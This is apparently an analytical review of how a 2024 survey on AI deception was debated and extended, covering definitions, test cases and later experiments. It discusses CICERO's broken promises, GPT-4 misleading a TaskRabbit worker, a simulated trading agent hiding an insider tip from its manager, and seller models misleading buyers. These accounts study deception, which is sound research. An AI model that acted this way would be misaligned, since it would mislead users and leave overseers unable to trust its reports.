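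Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on anecdote in AI research. One of their main examples, the TaskRabbit case, is also one of the survey's. They point out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and browsed the web for GPT-4. The prompts and transcript are not public, so outsiders cannot tell what hints the model received. The survey mentioned hints but also said that nobody had suggested lying, which readers cannot check without the transcript.

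Summerfield and colleagues cite the survey only once, where they suggest that models reported as deceptive may simply be prone to inadvertent factual errors. This doubt is reasonable for a model that repeats a common misconception, but not for CICERO's false assurances or Pluribus's bluffs, which were not factual errors. Park and colleagues had also set plain confabulation aside in their introduction. Summerfield and colleagues' criticism of the language used is more useful. They accept that a functionalist may have grounds to speak of a model's beliefs, but argue that many studies do not produce findings that justify it. They propose that a deceiver must mislead someone with false information while privately keeping an accurate representation of the facts.

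A researcher who had worked on four of the papers that Summerfield and colleagues criticised replied online, without mentioning the survey. The researcher welcomed their call for better controls and agreed that anecdotes cannot show how likely a behaviour is, but defended anecdotes as proof that it can happen. The researcher was much more critical of their views on language. They had compared a model to an actor, whose villainy on stage reveals little about the person playing the part. The researcher answered that this comparison supports talk of beliefs and desires, because the character has them and because users mostly meet the same character, the default assistant. This improves on the survey's role-play argument by specifying which role matters most. A commenter added that strategic deception cannot be defined without attributing beliefs to the deceiver, which the survey had tried to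 avoid doing.

### Four test cases

The practical differences between these positions show up when one applies them to particular cases.

| Case | Survey's definition | Intention-based definition | Accurate private representation, as Summerfield and colleagues require? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A poker bluff by Pluribus | Deceptive | Deceptive only if Pluribus has intentions | Yes: it has its own cards as input |
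| A promise CICERO breaks | Deceptive if part of a pattern that helps it win | Deceptive only if it never meant to keep the promise | Yes, if the plan already differed from the message |
| A common misconception a model repeats | Deceptive | Not deceptive | Unknown without examining the model |
| A random error | Not deceptive | Not deceptive | Usually not |

Read strictly, the survey's definition covers a poker bluff only if it gives the opponent a false belief. A good player mixes bluffs with strong hands, so an opponent who knows the mix will be unsure what a large bet means, without believing anything false.

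Whether CICERO's promise counts as deception depends heavily on the word "systematic". One broken promise cannot establish a pattern, and a promise that matched CICERO's plan when it was sent misleads the other player only if they still rely on it after the plan changes. If CICERO's plans count as intentions, an intention-based definition would classify the promise in the North Sea plot as deceptive but not this one, which roughly matches ordinary judgement.

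The survey's definition departs furthest from ordinary usage when it counts repeating a common misconception as deception. In the preprint, Park and colleagues report that GPT-4 got fewer than 60% of the multiple-choice questions right on a test built around such misconceptions, and they class these errors as deception by imitation. In the published version, the list of deception types that Bender read out omits imitation and contains only strategic deception, sycophancy and unfaithful reasoning. The shorter list is easier to defend, but the definition did not change, and it still covers a model that repeats what people wrongly believe.

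Mitchell said that these systems are not trained to pursue truth at all, which comes close to a deeper problem with the definition. If every language model pursues "some outcome other than the truth", the phrase excludes only systems such as a weather model trained purely to minimise forecasting errors, and every systematic mistake by a language model would count as deception.

On a stricter reading, the definition doesn't count regular incompetence as deception, and it still makes no claim about minds. The phrase "in the pursuit of" can mean that the falsehood itself must help to bring about the other outcome. Repeating the myth about cracking knuckles meets this condition, because people often write it and a model that gives it a high probability predicts their text better. Regularly miscounting the letters in a word doesn't, because the wrong count doesn't help the model to predict text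 or please anyone.

The stricter reading requires more evidence than the survey usually provides. The robot hand example meets this standard because the illusion won the rater's approval. CICERO's girlfriend excuse does not, because Park and colleagues say only that it "may have helped". Sycophancy is an uncertain case. If models flatter users to win approval, more training on human ratings should make them more sycophantic, but it did not in the experiments the survey cites.

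## How later research cited and revised the survey

Awesome LLM Papers, a website that catalogues research on language models, lists the survey with 79 citations but does not give the source database or the date of the count. Researchers cite both the preprint and the published paper, so a database that treats them as separate works will split the total. Even an exact count would not show whether the citing researchers adopted the survey's definition, repeated one of its anecdotes or disagreed with it. For example, Summerfield and colleagues' single sceptical mention counts as one citation, the same as a paper built on the survey's definition.

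### Passing mentions

Several papers on AI deception mention the survey but don't depend on it. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, cite the preprint as an overview and as their source for the story of GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA. They present the story as strategic deception and leave out the evaluator's hints, which Park and colleagues had disclosed in their own retelling of someone else's test.

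*Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites the survey's published version for the warning that AI deception is hard to detect, and uses its division of detection methods into consistency checks and examinations of a model's internals. Neither citation affects the paper's experiment, which is about lies told by humans.

A much longer survey from November 2025, *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, by Boyuan Chen and colleagues, cites the 2024 survey, among others, when it says that AI deception is a serious concern and that its definition is unsettled. It cites other sources for AlphaStar's feints, poker bluffs, sycophancy and unfaithful reasoning, which the 2024 survey also covers. The overlap may reflect the 2024 survey's influence, or just the small number of well-known cases.

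The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board lists the survey under "Additional Resources" on the web page for its policy brief on AI deception, without linking it to any claim. The board defines AI deception differently from the survey, as misleading people or other systems about what the AI system "knows, intends, or can do", and excludes ordinary mistakes. Under this definition, CICERO's promise to defend England would count as deception because it misled England about what CICERO planned, but a chatbot repeating the myth about cracking knuckles would not.

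### Keeping the definition broad

*The Secret Agenda* (2025), a study of strategic lying by language models, relies on the survey more directly. It follows Park and colleagues in focusing on observable behaviour, on the grounds that some rival definitions may anthropomorphise. Under its working definition, deceptive output misrepresents reality, appears strategically misleading, and lacks transparency, for example by not admitting uncertainty.

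This is looser than the definition it follows. It covers behaviour that could mislead, even if nobody ends up with a false belief, and it drops the word "systematic". If any one of the three features is enough, a model that sounds too confident counts as deceptive. The first feature also includes "knowingly false information", which is hard to identify without deciding what the model knows.

Jones and Bergen (2024) discuss the survey's choice of definition more carefully in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of persuasion and deception by language models. They place the survey among works that define deception without reference to mental states. They see the advantage of this approach but warn that a broad definition can lump random falsehoods together with falsehoods produced in response to rewards or instructions. The warning applies less to the survey's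 definition than to one that covers every false output, because the survey's word "systematic" excludes random errors.

Jones and Bergen define deception as manipulating someone by inducing false beliefs. They admit that it is often hard to establish what is false, because people dispute many claims and revise others. They also admit that their definition is broader than ordinary usage, which normally requires an intent to deceive, and concede that some of what it covers might be better described as "misleading output" or "incidental falsehoods". They keep the broad term because experiments often can't show which kind of falsehood occurred, and because even unplanned falsehoods pollute the information people rely on.

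Within this broad category, they reserve "strategic deception" for systems whose tendency to deceive changes with rewards, incentives or instructions. This improves on the survey's version, which requires the system to have reasoned that deception would promote a goal. A researcher can change an incentive and see whether the answers change, without first settling whether the system reasons or has goals.

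### Adding a benefit to the deceiver

Boyuan Chen and colleagues also avoid requiring intention, but they borrow their definition from the study of animal signals. A signaller sends a signal to a receiver, who forms a belief and acts on it. The signal is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

- the receiver's action brings the signaller an actual or potential gain;
- the action is reasonable, given what the receiver believes;
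- the receiver's belief conflicts with the signaller's own.

A bluff by Pluribus fits easily. Pluribus bets heavily on a weak hand, the opponent sensibly folds because the hand seems strong, and Pluribus wins the pot. The knuckle myth does not fit, because a reader who believes it does nothing that benefits the model.

The benefit condition also helps separate confabulation from learned deception, which the preprint had trouble doing. According to Boyuan Chen and colleagues, an invented reference that happens to please one user is an error. It becomes deception if three testable conditions hold: the model produces such references more readily when they benefit it, does so repeatedly in similar situations, and thereby changes what users believe and do.

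However, the third condition refers to the signaller's belief, even though Boyuan Chen and colleagues say their definition applies whether or not the system has anything like a mental state. They add that the receiver's belief need not be false. Under their definition, then, a model deceives someone if it wrongly represents a true statement as false and benefits from persuading them that the statement is true, although most people would call this a failed attempt at deception.

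It is also unclear what counts as a gain for a model. Boyuan Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that claims to be fair but behaves in a biased way, and benefits because people keep using it or rate it highly. Good ratings may be part of a model's training, but continued use mainly benefits the company that sells it.

### Restoring intention

Other researchers have kept intention in the definition of deception and tried to make it measurable. Jones and Bergen cite 2023 work by Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues as an example of defining intent through a system's behaviour or training rather than inner experience. *The Secret Agenda* summarises Ward and colleagues' definition of deception as intentionally communicating something false that the deceiver does not believe.

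Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, adapt a psychological definition of human deception to language models. They define deception as a deliberate attempt to conceal or fabricate facts to create or maintain a belief that the model "itself considers false". They split this into intention and behaviour, and measure each separately.

Wu and colleagues give a model a list of who can reach whom and ask whether one person can contact another. The chain of contacts is complete in some lists and missing a link in others. If the model makes more errors on one kind of list than the other, they take this as a sign of intention. To find out what the model believes, they later ask it a simpler question and look for a contradiction.

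Both steps are open to doubt. A model might make lopsided errors without intending to mislead, because it finds missing links harder to spot than complete chains. A correct answer to the easy question does not show that the model had worked out the hard one. The test also gives the model no apparent reason to deceive anyone about the contacts. Restoring intention brings the definition closer to ordinary usage, but the evidence of intention in this test is indirect.

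### Asking why a model produced a falsehood

Shkolnikov's *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) raises these objections to Wu and colleagues and discusses the survey's definition at length. Shkolnikov finds the definition useful for classifying risks, because it groups systems that can do similar harm whatever happens inside them, but considers it too coarse to explain why a model produced a particular falsehood. The paper describes four mistakes researchers can make when inferring the cause of an output.

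All four can arise in a 2023 experiment by Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues. GPT-4 played an AI investment manager at a fictional firm, received an insider tip, traded on it, and hid the tip when reporting to its manager.

Suppose a researcher asks the model afterwards why it hid the tip, and it answers that it wanted to protect the profit. The model may have made up this reason only in response to the question, which gave it new text to process. Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for treating such a report as proof of an earlier choice or reason.

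The denial may also have been due to chance. A language model scores the possible next words, and a sampling procedure then picks one, usually with some randomness. If the model gives "yes, I had inside information" a probability of 80% and "no" a probability of 20%, it will deny the tip in one report out of five, even though the truthful answer is more likely. Treating such a denial as the model's preference is "selection misattribution".

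A model that does favour the false answer may simply be bad at reporting what it did. A researcher can check this by looking at runs in which the model did not trade. If it falsely claims to have traded in those runs as often as it falsely denies trading in the others, protecting a profit does not explain its errors. "Utility misattribution" means calling a falsehood deceitful without showing that the advantage of misleading someone contributed to it.

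Even if the advantage matters, the deceptive strategy may have come from the experiment's setup or GPT-4's training data. Scheurer and colleagues gave the model its role and put it under pressure to perform, and the training data may have included stories about crooked traders. Shkolnikov calls the mistake of concluding that the model developed the strategy independently "emergence misattribution".

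The utility check is the most useful addition to the survey because it supplies the evidence needed under the stricter reading of "in the pursuit of". The point about sampling matters more for explaining a model's behaviour than for protecting people, since one report in five still misleads the manager who receives it.

Where the strategy came from has less to do with deception, because Shkolnikov's own definition of deceit allows the objective to come from outside the system. A model could therefore deceive without having devised the plan. Shkolnikov treats independent origin as a test of whether a model is an agent, and finds no existing experiment that passes it. It is hard to see how any experiment could, since everything a language model does depends on its training and input.

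Some of Shkolnikov's criticism does not apply to the survey. Shkolnikov's paper opens with a machine that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it, so a quarter of its runs look deceptive. Park and colleagues would not count these runs as deception, because false reports that arise by chance are not systematic. Shkolnikov also lists people's malicious use of AI-generated content as one of the survey's examples of deception, but the survey discusses it as a risk, not as learned deception.

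### New evidence about language models

The survey's best-known evidence of strategic deception by language models came from the TaskRabbit conversation and Hagendorff's burglar test. Abdulhai and colleagues examined many more conversations, with eight models and four tasks. In one task, a model played a seller who wanted a buyer to visit a house. The seller knew that the house had a garage and a basement, but was not big, had no backyard and was not in a quiet neighbourhood. A second model played a trusting buyer, and a third judged the conversation. The default prompt gave the seller a goal but contained no instruction to deceive.

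Abdulhai and colleagues' preferred measure, "belief misalignment", is close to the survey's idea of inducing false beliefs. It compares the listener's beliefs with the facts before and after the conversation:

*R* = (‖φ − *b*ₙ‖ − ‖φ − *b*₀‖) / *n*

Here φ is the list of facts, with 1 for true and 0 for false, *b*₀ and *b*ₙ are the listener's beliefs at the start and end, and *n* is the number of messages from the speaker. The bars mean the sum of the differences. A buyer who starts out undecided, at 0.5 on every feature, is 2.5 away from the truth. If the seller tells the truth about the garage and basement but falsely persuades the buyer that the house is big and quiet and has a backyard, the distance rises to 3. Over five messages, the score is (3 − 2.5) / 5 = 0.1, which is small despite three successful lies because the two truths offset them.

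Belief misalignment agreed with human judgement better than the alternative measures did. Twenty people rated 60 conversations for deceptiveness, and their ratings correlated at 0.79 with belief misalignment and at 0.67 with a count of the messages that the judging model classified as deceptive.

The headline result, that models deceive in about 26% of turns by default, seems to come from that weaker count, since 26% is the average of the counts for the four tasks. The two measures also rank the tasks differently. The judging model flagged the most deception in a bargaining game, the task on which Lewis and colleagues had trained the negotiating system described in the survey. Measured by belief misalignment, deception was lowest in that game and highest in an appeal for charity.

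The average belief misalignment was 0.41, on a scale that Abdulhai and colleagues adjusted to run from 0 to 1. The raw score is negative when a conversation brings the listener closer to the truth. If the researchers rescaled the whole range evenly, 0.5 means no change, and 0.41 means that listeners generally ended up slightly better informed. Comparisons between models are therefore safer to rely on than the average itself.

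The next table compares two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 before and after instruction-tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Higher scores mean more misleading conversations.

| Task | 8B, before | 8B, after | 70B, before | 70B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling a house visit | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Nutrition advice | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Appeal for charity | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
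| Bargaining over items | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that tuned models often become more deceptive in strategic tasks. Their figures support this for the house visit but not for bargaining, where the smaller model's score halved and the larger model's did not change. Park and colleagues had warned that training on human ratings can favour plausible answers over honest ones. The house results are consistent with that warning, but the nutrition and charity results suggest the opposite.

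Much of the original misleading talk may have done little to help the seller, judging by a further experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues. They trained the smaller Llama to avoid creating false beliefs. This lowered its score on the house task to 0.11, from 0.49 for the ordinary tuned model, but its success at the task also fell, from 0.53 to 0.40. When they instead trained it on a filtered set of example conversations, its score fell to 0.25 and its success hardly changed, at 0.52.

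As evidence that language models can mislead without being told to, this study is better than the TaskRabbit story because it covers many conversations and measures their effect on a listener. But the listeners were models set up to be trusting, and the role of a salesman invites exaggeration.

Shkolnikov's own experiments come closer to showing why a model conceals something. The experiments used two models that anyone can download, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and a version of the insider-trading story in which the trade had already taken place and the manager asked whether non-public information had reached the trading system. Shkolnikov measured how strongly each model favoured the concealing answer before random sampling.

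One comparison varied whether the manager already knew about the tip, and the answer did not affect profits. Concealment was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen when the manager did not know. When the question was worded so that "no" was the concealing answer, the differences were 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen, but they fell to 8 points and 1 point when "yes" was the concealing answer.

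This experiment is stronger evidence of strategic deception than the survey's examples, because it changed what the listener knew while holding the payoff fixed. The result is still narrow, since it comes from two models answering yes or no about a trade that Shkolnikov had written into the script.

Another of Shkolnikov's comparisons is less favourable to the idea that models work out deception for themselves. Some prompts gave the model the goal of keeping the profits and warned that disclosure would forfeit them. Others also told it to present the trade as the result of public analysis. This instruction raised concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, so a motive was much less effective than an instruction, at least for these two models.

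Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the survey, has since worked on a test that separates lying from being wrong. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) report that larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and that leading models often lied under pressure. They distinguish the two more strictly than the survey does, so a model that has learned the myth that cracking knuckles causes arthritis is inaccurate by their standard, but not dishonest. The results support the survey's concern about strategic lying, but not its decision to count common misconceptions as deception.

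The survey called for research into detecting deception, and a 2025 study by Wongkamjan and colleagues uses CICERO, the survey's leading example of a deceiver, to catch human liars in Diplomacy. CICERO estimates how good a set of moves is for each player, and the researchers use these estimates to calculate how much a proposal seems to offer its recipient, how much the recipient would lose if the proposer broke the agreement, and how much the proposer would gain if the recipient went along with it. A classifier combines these figures with the text of the message.

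Wongkamjan and colleagues tested their classifier on 1,000 messages containing 80 lies. It caught 19 of the lies and raised one false alarm, giving a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.24. Llama 3.1 8B, which judged the messages directly, caught more than half of the lies but flagged nearly half of all messages. Of the 61 lies the classifier missed, 41 contained no explicit proposal for it to evaluate. The method therefore works best on false offers of particular moves and would be little help against a false excuse like CICERO's claim about a girlfriend.
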